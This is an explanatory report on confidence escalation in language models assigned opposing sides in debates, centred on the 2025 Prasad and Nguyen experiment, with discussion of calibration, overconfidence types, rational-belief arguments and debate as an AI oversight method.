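# Confidence escalation in language models assigned sides in debates

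## Debates between language models and what the debaters are asked

Confidence escalation in a debate between language models is a rise, from one round to the next, in the average chance of winning that the debaters report. A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on them. Researchers can instruct one model to defend a statement and another to attack it, and ask both during the debate how likely they are to win. In the main experiment of this kind, both debaters usually answered well above 50 percent, and their answers rose as the debate continued, although only one could win.

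In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran debates between language models, using ten models from early 2025 that newer models have since replaced. In each debate, one model was told to argue for a motion and another to argue against it. One motion held that governments should move from operating in space themselves to regulating the private companies that do. Each model wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a rebuttal after reading both openings, and then a final speech after reading the first two rounds. After each speech, the researchers asked the model that wrote it how likely it was to win, on a scale from 0 to 100. Its opponent never saw the answer. The model answered before reading its opponent's speech from the same round, so its first answer was based only on the motion, its assigned side and its own opening speech.

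The debaters' confidence that they would win averaged 72.9 in their first answers and 83.3 in their last. One of the two debaters wins each debate, whichever way the judge leans, so accurate answers would have averaged 50 in every round. The excess grew from about 23 points to 33 while each side was reading more of the case against it.

### Arguing a side, and judging

A language model generates text one word or piece of a word at a time, continuing from all the text it has been given. In a debate, that text consists of its instructions, the motion and the speeches so far. If the instructions tell the model to oppose the motion, the natural continuation is a speech against it. If they tell it to support the motion, the same model produces a speech in favour. It needs no view of its own on space policy to do either, and its assigned side, the position it must argue, may be the opposite of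 what it would answer to a neutral question. The assigned side and the debater's own earlier speeches are still in the text when the model is asked about winning.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) separated the side a model argued from the model's own opinion. The researchers chose subjective questions, recorded which position each model preferred to defend before any debate began, and then had every debater argue both stances against every opponent. Having them argue both stances guards against a confound, since a debater that always drew the easier side would look more skilled than it was.

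A judge, either a person or another model, reads the speeches and picks the winner. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the experimenters instruct the model judge to assess the strengths and weaknesses of the key arguments step by step, decide which of two opposing statements is correct, and give a confidence from 0 to 100. In one version, the judge also starts with an assigned belief. It must rely only on that belief and the debate, not on outside knowledge, and revise the belief only if the debate gives strong enough reasons.

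Judges in other experiments may have to decide which debater argued better rather than which statement is true. In either case, a debater that reports its win probability is predicting the judge's decision. It could, without contradiction, treat the motion as false and still predict that it will win arguing for it, because its opponent is weak or the judge is easy to sway. A high win probability is therefore not by itself evidence that a model has come to accept its side.

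### Two uses of debate

Two research programmes use the word "debate", and the reported numbers have a different role in each.

The older programme, which this report calls debate for oversight, uses debate to help people supervise AI systems. People can check an AI system's work directly only while it is simple enough for them to follow. For work beyond that point, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two systems argue in front of a human judge, each exposing the flaws in the other's case. Both systems see a question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge names a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, and each system tries to maximise its own probability of winning. Prasad and Nguyen asked their debaters to estimate this same probability. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025)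 describes the form of the idea that most readers now meet, in which two AI systems argue for opposing positions and a human judge determines the winner.

In the original proposal, Irving and his co-authors let the debaters choose their answers, and both could give the same one. They considered it an advantage that neither debater had to lie. They assigned sides only for experiments. In the one they carried out, two programs had an image of a handwritten digit, and the judge, a small program, received only the four or six pixels that they chose to reveal. One debater had to name the true digit and the other a false one, so that the experiment could test whether the honest side would win. Experimenters have good reason to keep assigning sides, since this guarantees a disagreement to study. But evidence about models with assigned sides applies more directly to experiments of this type than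 to systems whose debaters may choose what to defend.

In the other programme, multi-agent deliberation, several models try to reach a joint answer. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) describes a procedure in which several copies of a model first answer a question separately. Each copy then reads and criticises the other answers and updates its own, over several rounds, until the group agrees. The copies almost always settled on one answer. There is no judge, and no model is assigned a side to defend. In an example from *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026), two models discuss a yes-or-no question about cause and effect. Qwen3, randomly chosen to speak first, persuaded DeepSeek-R1 to abandon its initial conclusion, and the two agreed on "no", the correct answer.

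Deliberation works through changes of mind like this one, but a debater with an assigned side can't change its position. Irving and his co-authors remark that under optimal play, a debater that switches arguments admits defeat and loses. A model instructed to oppose the motion has to keep opposing it even if the other side's rebuttal is devastating, so it can register that its case is in trouble only in its private confidence rating. In deliberation, these ratings can influence the group. The protocol in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), for instance, shows each model its peers' reasoning in descending order of stated confidence.

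### Stated confidence and calibration

Stated confidence is the degree of certainty that a model expresses in words or numbers when asked. People who deliberate together have other cues to each other's uncertainty, but *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that models exchanging text lack those cues and have to express confidence verbally. A debater's reported win probability is its stated confidence that it will win. The model generates this number the same way it generates its speeches, and whether the number corresponds to anything that could be called a belief is an open question.

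Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster makes 100 statements at 70 percent confidence, about 70 of them turn out true. If only 50 do, the forecaster is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and if 85 do, the forecaster is underconfident by 15. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so one failed forecast at 70 percent is little evidence of poor calibration. Well-calibrated forecasts at that level fail about three times in ten.

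Language models can be very poorly calibrated. *The Cost of Consensus* found the widest gap between confidence and accuracy when Ministral, a small model from the French company Mistral, was tested on GSM-Hard, a set of school-style arithmetic problems with large numbers. After exchanging answers with copies of itself, Ministral reported an average confidence of 98.1 but was right 14.4 percent of the time.

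To be useful, a debater's stated confidence needs more than good calibration; it must also be higher in the debates the debater wins than in those it loses, a property usually called discrimination. A debater that answered "50" after every speech would be perfectly calibrated over a balanced set of debates, but its answers would not help predict which ones it would win. *The Cost of Consensus* measured something close to discrimination as the correlation between stated confidence and correctness, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Before the models had seen each other's answers, the correlations lay between 0.024 and 0.166. The stated numbers were too high and also nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Training may be able to improve poor calibration. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* describes a method that rewards a model for giving higher confidence to its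 correct answers and lower confidence to its wrong ones.

Checking calibration on a quiz requires an answer key, and the difficulty of the questions complicates comparisons between sets of confidence reports. Debates avoid both problems, which Prasad and Nguyen give as a reason for their design. A motion that is hard to defend is easy to oppose, so averaging the two sides' reports cancels out the difficulty. Two high confidence reports in the same debate suggest overconfidence, whether or not the motion is true.

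### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) sorts the errors that psychologists had called "overconfidence" into three kinds. Overestimation is too high an opinion of one's own performance, as when a student believes she got five out of ten quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high relative to others, as when she thinks her score was the best in the class but half the class did better. Overprecision is too much certainty in an estimate. When researchers ask people for ranges that they are 90 percent sure contain the true values of quantities such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain those values less than half the time.

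A debater's claim to be winning falls mainly under overplacement, since winning means doing better than a particular opponent in the eyes of a particular judge. A debater can assess its own speech correctly and still be too confident of winning because it underrates its opponent's speech. The classification is slightly inexact, because Moore and Healy discuss contestants' pessimism about winning under placement but also mention a person's "chance of success" in their definition of overestimation.

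The distinction matters because the first two errors often run in opposite directions. Moore and Healy propose that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they rely on their prior expectations, especially when judging others. Suppose everyone expects to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it is so easy that everyone scores 9. A student who senses that it went well might guess 8 for herself and 7 for the rest. She has underestimated her own score but still ranked herself too high. On a hard quiz, the same reasoning leads people to overestimate their scores and rank themselves too low. The student need not be vain to rank herself too high, since she is drawing sensible inferences from limited information about the others.

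Contests can produce too little confidence on both sides. Moore and Healy cite a study by Windschitl, Kruger and Simms in which students estimated their chances of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. The average answer was 6 percent. Two average contestants' estimates would therefore add up to 12 percent, while those of the 2025 debaters added up to 146 percent or more. Being in a contest is not enough to push both sides' estimates above 50 percent.

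Researchers have begun to look for overplacement in language models too. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) had models answer questions and state their confidence in the role of a randomly chosen person, an expert or a layman, then compared their overconfidence in those roles with their overconfidence as themselves. Those models had only an imagined rival, whereas a debater can read its opponent's speeches from the second round onwards. Don Moore has now given people and language models the same task, guessing how others answered a survey, to measure all three kinds of overconfidence in both. The Social Science Prediction Platform is accepting forecasts of his results until 30 November 2026, under the title *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*.

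### Escalation and mutual overestimation

Confidence escalation is a rise in the average reported win probability from one round to the next. Mutual overestimation is a separate pattern, in which the two debaters in one debate report win probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent.

Mutual overestimation and escalation can each occur without the other. If both debaters report a confidence of 75 after every speech, they show mutual overestimation throughout but no escalation. If both start at 30 and climb to 45, their confidence escalates, but the total stays below 100. A debater may also have good reason to become much more confident. When one side rises from 50 to 90 as its opponent falls from 50 to 10, the average stays at 50, which is roughly what one would hope to see when one side is clearly winning.

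Overestimation can be called "mutual" even when only one debater is wrong. Suppose the debaters report *p* and *q*, and the first debater's actual chance of winning is *w*, so the second's is 100 − *w*. The first has overestimated by *p* − *w* and the second by *q* − (100 − *w*). These errors add up to *p* + *q* − 100, so the total can be calculated without knowing *w*. Reports of 90 and 30, for example, contain 20 points of overestimation. All 20 belong to the first debater if the actual chances are 70 and 30, and to the second if they are 90 and 10. Only the outcomes of many debates can show how the error divides between the two.

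## The 2025 experiment and its results

Prasad and Nguyen designed their experiment so that the two reports in a debate would reveal the debaters' combined error. They posted the paper on 25 May 2025 and revised it twice by 9 June. The third version still contains two inconsistencies between its main text and appendices, and both affect how to interpret the results.

### How a debate ran

The ten models came from five developers: Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), OpenAI (GPT-4o mini and o3-mini), Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B), Alibaba (Qwen-Max and QwQ-32B) and DeepSeek. DeepSeek's two were its general chat model and a smaller "distilled" model, which it made by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the output of its own larger model, R1. Three of the ten (o3-mini, QwQ-32B and the distilled model) are reasoning models, which write out their working at length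 before they answer.

Prasad and Nguyen used six policy motions in the style of competitive debating. Besides the motion on space, one would require large television broadcasters to give equal prime-time coverage to the bigger political parties, and another would let voters remove US state governors through recall elections. The others would put the G20 countries into a single carbon trading market, cap any one shareholder's voting rights in the largest social media platforms, and encourage professors to campaign publicly on issues in their field. No reference work settles any of these, so a debater can't infer its chances of winning from knowing the right answer.

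In each of the three rounds, the two models wrote their speeches at the same time, and then each reported its chance of winning. In the rebuttal, each model had to respond to specific claims by its opponent and defend its own. In the final speech, each had to identify the main points of disagreement and argue that its side had won them.

The models stated their confidence as a numerical bet on the debate's outcome, and in most debates only the experimenters saw the bet.

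Each debater reported its confidence just after answering everything its opponent had said so far and before seeing the reply. It therefore always had one more of its own speeches to consider than of its opponent's: one against none at the first report, two against one at the second and three against two at the third. A debater that failed to allow for this would be somewhat too confident in every round. But the timing does not explain a rise in confidence, because the imbalance shrinks in relative terms as the debate goes on, and a debater that simply counted the arguments would have become less confident.

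Prasad and Nguyen did not ask the models for their confidence before the opening speech or after the opponent's final speech, though both reports would have been useful. Without the earlier report, it is unclear how much of the confidence in the first answer was there as soon as the model learned its side and how much came from writing a speech in favour of it. The later report would have been the only one made with the whole debate in front of the debater.

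### The four conditions

Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates in each of four conditions, 240 in all. In the cross-model condition, two different models debated each other. Ten models can form 45 pairs, so a full tournament on six motions would have taken 270 debates. They ran fewer than a quarter of these and chose the pairings partly by earlier results. Each model therefore gave about twelve reports per round, but its opponents were not randomly selected.

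The other three conditions were self-debates, in which each model debated a copy of itself on each of the six motions. Two copies of a model are equally skilled, which makes their confidence reports easier to interpret than those from the cross-model debates, where a better debater should report more than 50. Skill gaps between models can be considerable. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, OpenAI's o3 had a better than 0.6 probability of winning against every other model in the comparison.

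The three kinds of self-debate differed in what the experimenters added to the prompt:

- In the standard self-debate, a sentence informed the model that it was facing an equally capable language model.
- In the second version, the prompt also stated that the model had "exactly a 50% chance" of winning.
- In the public version, the prompt explained that both debaters would see each other's reported confidence.

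### The averages round by round

The average reports, on the scale from 0 to 100, were as follows.

| Condition | After opening | After rebuttal | After final speech | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 10.4 |
| Self-debate | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 11.1 |
| Self-debate, odds given as 50 percent | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 7.1 |
| Self-debate, public reports | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 10.7 |

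Confidence rose from each round to the next in every condition. In the cross-model debates and the standard self-debates, the second increase was slightly larger than the first, so confidence showed no sign of levelling off. By the end, both sides were very confident in a large share of the debates.

The first column shows the models' average confidence before any debater had read anything by its opponent, so the differences between conditions there must come from the wording of the prompt, apart from chance variation. On that reading, telling the models that their opponent was equally capable lowered the average by about 9 points, and telling them that the odds were even lowered it by another 14. The models did respond to information about their chances, and when they were told the odds, their average confidence matched them exactly.

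In that condition, the odds in the prompt stayed the same throughout the debate, and although one copy might have pulled ahead of the other, both could not have. Yet average confidence rose by almost 6 points once the debaters had read each other's openings and written their rebuttals, and by only 1.3 points after that. The stated odds did not prevent escalation, though they seem to have limited it.

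Making the confidence reports public changed very little. Average confidence stayed within about a point of the standard self-debate average throughout. The averages show no sign that debaters bluffed or became more modest when the opponent could see their numbers.

This comparison depends on what the prompt in the public condition contained, and the first inconsistency is that the main text describes it as lacking the 50 percent statement, while the prompt printed in the appendix includes it. If the appendix is right, the same statement brought the opening average down to 50.0 in one condition but left it at 63.5 in the other. The results for individual models make that hard to believe. For example, o3-mini's opening average was exactly 50 when the prompt gave the odds, but 72.1 in the public condition. It is more likely that the main text is correct and the appendix reproduces the wrong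 prompt, but only the logs of the runs could show which prompt was used.

The second inconsistency is in the "grand overall" row, where the opening average is 72.92 in the main text and 62.62 in the appendix. The opening averages of the four conditions add up to 250.5, a quarter of which is 62.6, so the appendix figure is the average over all 240 debates. The main text appears to repeat the cross-model figure in that row by mistake. The often-quoted opening average of 72.9 describes only debates between different models with no information about the opponent's strength. Across all of Prasad and Nguyen's three-round debates, the opening average was 10 points lower.

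### Differences between the models

The averages also conceal large differences between models, which are already plain in the opening reports.

| Model | Cross-model | Self-debate | Odds given as 50 percent | Public reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 71.7 | 71.3 | 54.6 | 73.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.3 | 56.3 | 50.1 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek chat model | 74.6 | 54.6 | 49.2 | 56.3 |
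| DeepSeek R1, distilled | 79.1 | 76.7 | 55.8 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.4 | 43.3 | 36.3 | 34.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.5 | 68.8 | 53.3 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.0 | 67.1 | 57.1 | 72.9 |
| o3-mini | 77.5 | 70.0 | 50.0 | 72.1 |
| Qwen-Max | 73.3 | 62.1 | 43.3 | 64.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 78.8 | 70.8 | 50.4 | 71.7 |

In the cross-model debates, all ten models initially rated their chances of winning well above 50%. The three reasoning models were the most confident, so reasoning at length before answering evidently did not make them more cautious about their chances. Three models are too few to show that reasoning makes overconfidence worse.

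Being told that they faced an equal opponent lowered some models' confidence far more than others'. DeepSeek's chat model dropped by 20 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash by 22, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 3 27B hardly changed, so the overall average drop of 9 points was not typical. Gemini's results were the most unusual. Its opening confidence was below 50 in all three kinds of self-debate, so the confidence of its two copies added up to less than 100 percent, the reverse of mutual overestimation. Its confidence in self-debates also varied much more from one debate to the next than that of most other models.

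The opening average of 50.0 in the third column is partly luck, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Four models opened within a point of 50, but GPT-4o mini, the distilled DeepSeek model, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma opened above it despite the prompt, and Qwen-Max and Gemini opened well below it. The two low models moving up to 50 can't explain all of the later increase in that condition. That alone would have raised the average by 2 points, and it rose by 7.

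The increase in confidence varied just as much between models. In the cross-model debates, Gemma, one of the least confident models at the start, rose by 20.8 points, from 67.5 to 88.3. QwQ-32B, which started among the most confident, finished with the highest average, 92.8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen-Max each gained about 15 points, while DeepSeek's chat model gained only about 6 and Gemini's confidence did not rise.

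When the prompt gave the odds as 50 percent, o3-mini and QwQ-32B ended the debate with the same confidence they started with. The average increase across all ten models was 7 points, so the other eight must have risen by about 9 points on average. Both steady models escalated when the prompt did not give the odds, so they do not escalate under every prompt. It is less clear whether they judged their position correctly, because the prompt contained the right answer. They could have weighed the speeches and concluded that the debate was even, or simply repeated the number they were given.

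### The four-round variant

Prasad and Nguyen also ran 28 four-round debates with five of the models. Average reported confidence rose from 49.7 after the first speech to 58.6 after the last, which they rightly count as further evidence of escalation. The increase of 8.9 points was close to those in the main conditions, but it was spread over three steps instead of two, so confidence rose by about 3 points a round, compared with about 5 in the cross-model debates.

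The opening average of 49.7 is harder to explain, because it is almost exactly what accurate debaters would report. If language models were overconfident about debates in general, they should have been overconfident here too. The choice of models doesn't explain the difference, since the same five opened at an average of 72.7 in the three-round cross-model debates. The opponent's speeches don't explain it either, because no debater had read any before the first report. It is hard to see how the prospect of a fourth round alone could lower confidence by 23 points, and with 56 opening reports, a gap of that size is too large to put down to chance.

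The remaining explanation is some difference in the instructions or the procedure. The four-round figures closely resemble those from the self-debates whose prompt stated the odds, where confidence rose from 50.0 to 57.1. A similar sentence in the four-round prompt would explain the resemblance, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that the prompt included one.

The variant helps distinguish debaters' initial overconfidence from the rise in their confidence during the debate. Average opening confidence ranged from 49.7 to 72.9 across the five set-ups, which suggests that initial overconfidence depends heavily on how the experimenter describes the contest. Escalation is the more robust finding, because confidence rose by a total of 7.1 to 11.1 points in all five set-ups, including the two in which debaters began with almost no average error.

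### How far the statistics can be trusted

Each condition yielded 120 reports per round, two from each of 60 debates. Prasad and Nguyen used t-tests to check whether the averages differed from 50 and whether they rose between rounds. A t-test compares a difference with its standard error, the amount it would typically vary by chance. The standard error shrinks as the number of observations grows, but only if the observations are independent of each other.

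The 120 confidence reports are not independent. Each model gave about twelve, and a model that starts one debate with high confidence tends to start the next with high confidence too. Twenty reports come from debates on each motion. The two reports from one debate follow the same speeches, and in a self-debate the same model gave both. Treating the reports as independent makes the standard errors too small, so the results look more certain than they are.

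A rough way to check how much this matters is to count each model's average as a single observation instead of treating every report as independent. This reduces the cross-model opening average, based on 120 reports from ten models, from about 32 standard errors above 50 to about 15. In the standard self-debates, the same change reduces the figure from about 10 to a little over 4. Both results remain clear, but the second is less than half as strong as it first appeared, largely because of Gemini.

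The rise in confidence also holds up. In the cross-model debates, nine of the ten models ended more confident than they began. If each had been as likely to fall as to rise, nine or more rises would occur in about one in a hundred such experiments. That figure slightly overstates the strength of the evidence, because the ten models come from five developers and are not independent. Models from the same company tend to share training data and methods, and the distilled DeepSeek model is based on a Qwen model.

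The results for individual models rest on much less data. Gemma's 20.8-point increase, for example, comes from about a dozen debates, and the models did not all face the same set of opponents. This is good evidence that Gemma's confidence rose steeply, but not that it rose more steeply than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Repeating the experiment would probably change any ranking of the ten models by how much their confidence rose.

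Using only six motions is a more serious limitation, and adjusting the standard errors for shared models doesn't address it. Some motions are easier to defend than others, which cancels out between the two sides, but a type of motion may make both sides more confident at once. On a broad policy question, a debater can nearly always find a reply, and no single fact will refute its case. If the motions had been about arithmetic or the contents of a document, a rebuttal might have exposed a clear error, and the debater who made it might have become less confident. The experiment can't test this because all six motions were of the same kind.

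### Later studies

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication in which models from late 2025 or 2026 argue assigned sides and estimate their chances of winning after every speech. The round-by-round figures therefore come from one experiment with now outdated models, and it is unknown how newer models would answer.

Several later experiments had similar designs but measured something else. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* recorded how often each model won, not how often it expected to win. The only overlap with the 2025 experiment is Gemini 2.0 Flash, which took part in both. Judges in the later experiment rated it among the least persuasive models, and it was more likely to lose than to win in most of its matchups. This record does not justify its low estimate of its chances in the self-debates, because even a weak debater wins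 half the time against its own copy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used three-round debates with assigned statements, a format close to that of the 2025 experiment, but studied how accurate the judges were.

The closest work to an extension of this experiment is Vamosi and Forkert's study of debates about cause and effect, in which two models defended answers they had reached themselves and could abandon. Neither model ever started with a confidence below 60 percent. A model's confidence did not fall when it kept its answer after criticism, and when it gave in, it often became more confident in its opponent's answer than it had been in its own. The models were much more confident in the answers they finally agreed on than in their initial answers.

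Part of that increase may have been justified. These questions have correct answers, and two models that agree after an argument are more likely to be right than either was alone if the argument corrects errors. Vamosi and Forkert counted 577 cases in which the first speaker was wrong and more than 90 percent confident, and the debate corrected the answer. This cannot justify an increase in both opponents' confidence in a zero-sum contest. The models that kept their answers are more comparable to the debaters in the 2025 experiment, who could not change their assigned sides. Criticism did not lower these models' confidence, even though nobody had told them to defend their answers. But their confidence did not clearly rise either, whereas Prasad and Nguyen found a steady increase in debaters who never changed sides.

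*The Cost of Consensus* tested copies of small models that exchanged answers without assigned sides, and its results show a practical obstacle to looking for escalation in other settings. Depending on the model, between 78.5 and 95.6 percent of all confidence scores were exactly 100. For two of the three models, more than half of the teams consisted of copies that all reported the same number. Scores that start at the top of the scale cannot rise, so an experimenter could not detect escalation in them, however the models responded to argument. The models in the 2025 experiment, which were asked about winning a debate, mostly gave opening answers between 50 and 80, which left room for the increase to show.

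## What two rational debaters would report

Two honest and perfectly rational debaters can both expect to win, because neither has read the other's newest speech and so they have different information. Prasad and Nguyen call it "a logical impossibility" in their abstract for both debaters to claim a better than 75 percent chance of winning, and they extend this to any two reports above 50 percent in their results section. A single observer who gave each debater a 75 percent chance would be contradicting himself, since only one can win, but these reports come from two different people.

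### Two high reports without a mistake

Suppose every speech is either strong or weak, with equal probability. A strong speech beats a weak one 80 percent of the time, and two equally good speeches each win half the time. Each debater knows how good its own speech is but knows nothing about its opponent's. A debater with a strong speech has a 50 percent chance of winning if its opponent's speech is also strong and an 80 percent chance if its opponent's is weak. These two cases are equally likely, so it should report the average, 65 percent. A debater with a weak speech should report 35 percent, the average of 20 and 50.

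Both speeches are strong in a quarter of all debates. Both debaters then report 65, which adds up to 130, and neither has reasoned badly. Their reports are calibrated, because debaters who report 65 win 65 percent of their debates overall. They win only half of their debates against another strong speech, but when they report, they can't tell whether the opposing speech is strong.

In another quarter of the debates, both speeches are weak and the reports add up to 70. In the remaining half, one debater reports 65 and the other 35. The average total is therefore 100. Two rational debaters can both report high confidence in some debates, but these are offset by debates in which both report low confidence.

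Prasad and Nguyen's introduction makes a sounder version of their claim, about two models that see the same transcript. Two calibrated debaters with exactly the same information would give probabilities that add up to 100%. But in the experiment, the transcripts always differed by the two newest speeches.

### When each side knows the other's estimate

In 1976, the economist Robert Aumann proved that two rational people with a common prior must assign an event the same probability if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge. A common prior means that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. The result holds even if the two people have different evidence and never reveal it. If two debaters agree on the probability that the proposition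 (the side defending the motion) will win, the chances of winning they report must add up to 100%.

In the example, the debaters agree after one exchange of estimates. Only a debater with a strong speech would report 65, so if both report 65, they learn that both speeches are strong and revise their estimates to 50. If one reports 65 and the other 35, they revise to 80 and 20. With more complicated evidence, people may have to exchange estimates several times before they agree.

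The self-debates with public reports resembled this arrangement. A debater that reported 65 and then saw its copy report the same number had a reason to move towards 50, but on average the debaters moved away from 50.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because each debater gained new private information by writing another speech before its next report. A debater might also have dismissed its opponent's number as a bluff or overconfidence. But its opponent was a copy of itself, so most reasons to distrust the opponent's estimate were also reasons to distrust its own. New private information can make two estimates differ in a particular debate, but it doesn't explain why both would rise on average.

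### Why calibrated reports average 50

High reports from both sides of a single debate don't prove that either debater made an error, but the average report over many debates can reveal one. Each debate has one winner and one loser, so half of all reports come from debaters who win. If the reports are calibrated, their average must equal that share, 50 percent. In symbols, let *p* be a report and let *w* be 1 if the debater wins and 0 if it loses. Calibration means that E[*w* | *p*] = *p*, where E stands for the average, so E[*p*] = E[*w*] = 1/2.

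This argument holds whether the judge is an expert, a biased model or a coin flip, as long as the judge names one winner. It also holds regardless of how much the debaters know. More information spreads calibrated reports out, for instance from 35 and 65 in the example to 20, 50 and 80, but their average stays at 50.

Rational debaters can be miscalibrated. A debater that has never met the judge might wrongly believe that judges like its style, and reason correctly from that belief. This is a weaker defence of the models in the self-debates, where the same model gave both reports. Before they write anything, the two copies differ only in their assigned sides, so if the model gives the supporter of a motion a 60 percent chance, it should give the opponent 40 percent. Yet the opening reports in the standard self-debates added up to an average of 128 percent. Honest reasoning could explain that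 total only if the models' opening speeches kept turning out better than the models had expected.

The Brier score measures the size of this error. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A debater that wins half its debates but always estimates its chance of winning at 83 percent scores (0.17² + 0.83²)/2, or about 0.36. It would score about 0.30 if it always estimated 73 percent, roughly the cross-model opening average, and 0.25 if it always estimated 50 percent. A debater that followed the averages would therefore have become less accurate as the debate went on.

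The actual reports varied, which would have improved the score if winners tended to report higher numbers than losers. In the cross-model debates, however, they varied too little to make up for being too high on average. The closing reports had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of only 10 points, compared with 50 for the outcomes, half of which were 0 and half 100. Even if the reports had followed the verdicts as closely as possible, the gaps between report and outcome would have had a standard deviation of 40 points, which adds 0.16 to the score. The average report was 33 points too high, which adds another 0.11. The best possible score was therefore 0.27, worse than the 0.25 a debater would have received for ignoring every speech and always answering 50.

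### How the closing reports were paired

Prasad and Nguyen's appendix gives the combinations of closing reports, so readers can calculate how often both debaters reported confidence above or below a given level.

| Condition | Both above 75 | Both above 50 | Neither above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model | 61.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Self-debate | 35.0% | 95.0% | 0% |
| Self-debate, odds given as 50 percent | 0% | 61.7% | 23.3% |
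| Self-debate, public reports | 33.3% | 93.3% | 1.7% |
| All 240 debates | 32.5% | 87.5% | 6.2% |

The main text gives a different figure, stating that both sides exceeded 50 in 61.7 percent of all 240 debates. That is the sum of two categories in the appendix, debates with both reports between 51 and 75 (29.2 percent) and debates with both above 75 (32.5 percent). It seems to omit the 25.8 percent of debates with one report in each range, in which both sides were also above 50. Including them gives the correct total of 87.5 percent. The error is easy to miss because 61.7 percent also happens to be the share of cross-model debates in which both sides were above 75.

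In the cross-model debates, all 120 closing reports were above 50, including the 60 from debaters that lost. Two rational debaters would sometimes both report low confidence, as well as sometimes both reporting high. Of the 120 debates in the cross-model and standard self-debate conditions, 117 ended with both sides above 50 and none with both sides at or below 50.

Calibration also limits how often both debaters can be above 75. Only one of them can win, so high reports can reach a 75 percent success rate only if there are other debates in which just one side is above 75 and that side wins. One debate of the first type and two of the second contain four high reports and three winners, which is exactly 75 percent. Calibrated debaters could therefore both be above 75 in at most a third of debates, and they would reach that limit only if every other debate had one side above 75 and that side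 won.

In the cross-model condition, both sides reported confidence above 75 in 37 of 60 debates. The limit would allow about 20, and chance would usually change that number by about four. In another 19 debates, one side was above 75. Even if the more confident side had won all 19, only 56 of the 93 reports above 75, or 60 percent, would have come from winners, so these reports were too high whatever the verdicts were. In standard self-debates, both sides were above 75 in 35 percent of debates, which is barely over the limit and could be chance. The evidence that those reports were too high is therefore their average of 75.2.

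### Unequal sides and unequal models

The models differed in skill, and some motions may have been easier to oppose than to defend, so 50 percent was the wrong benchmark for many individual debaters. But accurate reports from the two sides of a debate would still average 50 percent, whether their chances of winning were 50 and 50 or 70 and 30.

The sides do seem to have been unequal, as judged by the AI jury that Prasad and Nguyen used for the 60 cross-model debates. The jury had six members, two copies each of QwQ-32B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek's chat model. Each member read the debate without the confidence reports, chose a winner and gave its confidence in that choice. The side with the higher total confidence won. The opposition won 71.7 percent of the debates, although Prasad and Nguyen had adapted the motions to be fair to both sides.

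If this reflects the opposition's true chances, fair reports before the debate would have been about 72 for the opposition and 28 for the proposition. If both sides actually opened near the overall average of 73, the opposition was nearly right and the proposition was about 45 points too confident.

The jury was too unreliable to establish how the error was divided. It was unanimous in only 38.3 percent of the debates. In 19 of the 60 debates two judges dissented, and in seven the jury split three against three, so the judges' stated confidence decided the winner. The jury was divided in 80 percent of the debates on voting rights in social media companies, compared with 50 percent of those on space. Identical debates sometimes received different verdicts, and two of the three judging models had also debated. Prasad and Nguyen sensibly do not base their main findings on the jury's verdicts,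 which the averaging argument makes unnecessary.

Prasad and Nguyen go too far when they write that the win probability in a self-debate must be exactly 50 percent, because one copy's side may be easier to argue than the other's. If judges favour the opposition, the opposing copy is more likely to win, and the prompt that gave the odds as even was wrong. In one self-debate transcript they print, the opposing copy rated its own side slightly stronger because the motion would cause practical difficulties. This is a fair reason to report more than 50, provided the same model would report correspondingly less when defending the motion.

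### Why rational confidence does not rise predictably

The averaging argument applies to a single round. Between rounds, a rational debater often changes its mind, but it can't expect to change it in a particular direction. If it expects to be more confident after its next speech, it already has a reason to be more confident now. Probability theorists call this the martingale property, written E[*p*(*t*+1) | *p*(*t*)] = *p*(*t*), which means that the debater's current probability equals the average of its possible next probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is.

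Each speech changes a debater's estimate of its chance of winning, but the possible increases and decreases cancel out on average. Before writing, a debater puts its chance at 50 percent. It is equally likely to find that its speech is strong and move up to 65 or that it is weak and move down to 35, so the expected value is still 50. A debater at 65 that then reads its opponent's speech moves to either 50 or 80, and the average of those is 65.

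The debaters in the experiment wrote a new speech before every report, but this doesn't justify a predictable rise in confidence, even though each speech presumably contained good points for its own side. From the beginning, a debater could foresee that it would write a rebuttal with good points and that its opponent would write one too, so it should have taken this into account in its opening report. After that, its confidence should rise only if its speech turns out better than expected, and fall if it turns out worse. With accurate expectations, these changes would balance out over many debates, but average confidence rose in every condition.

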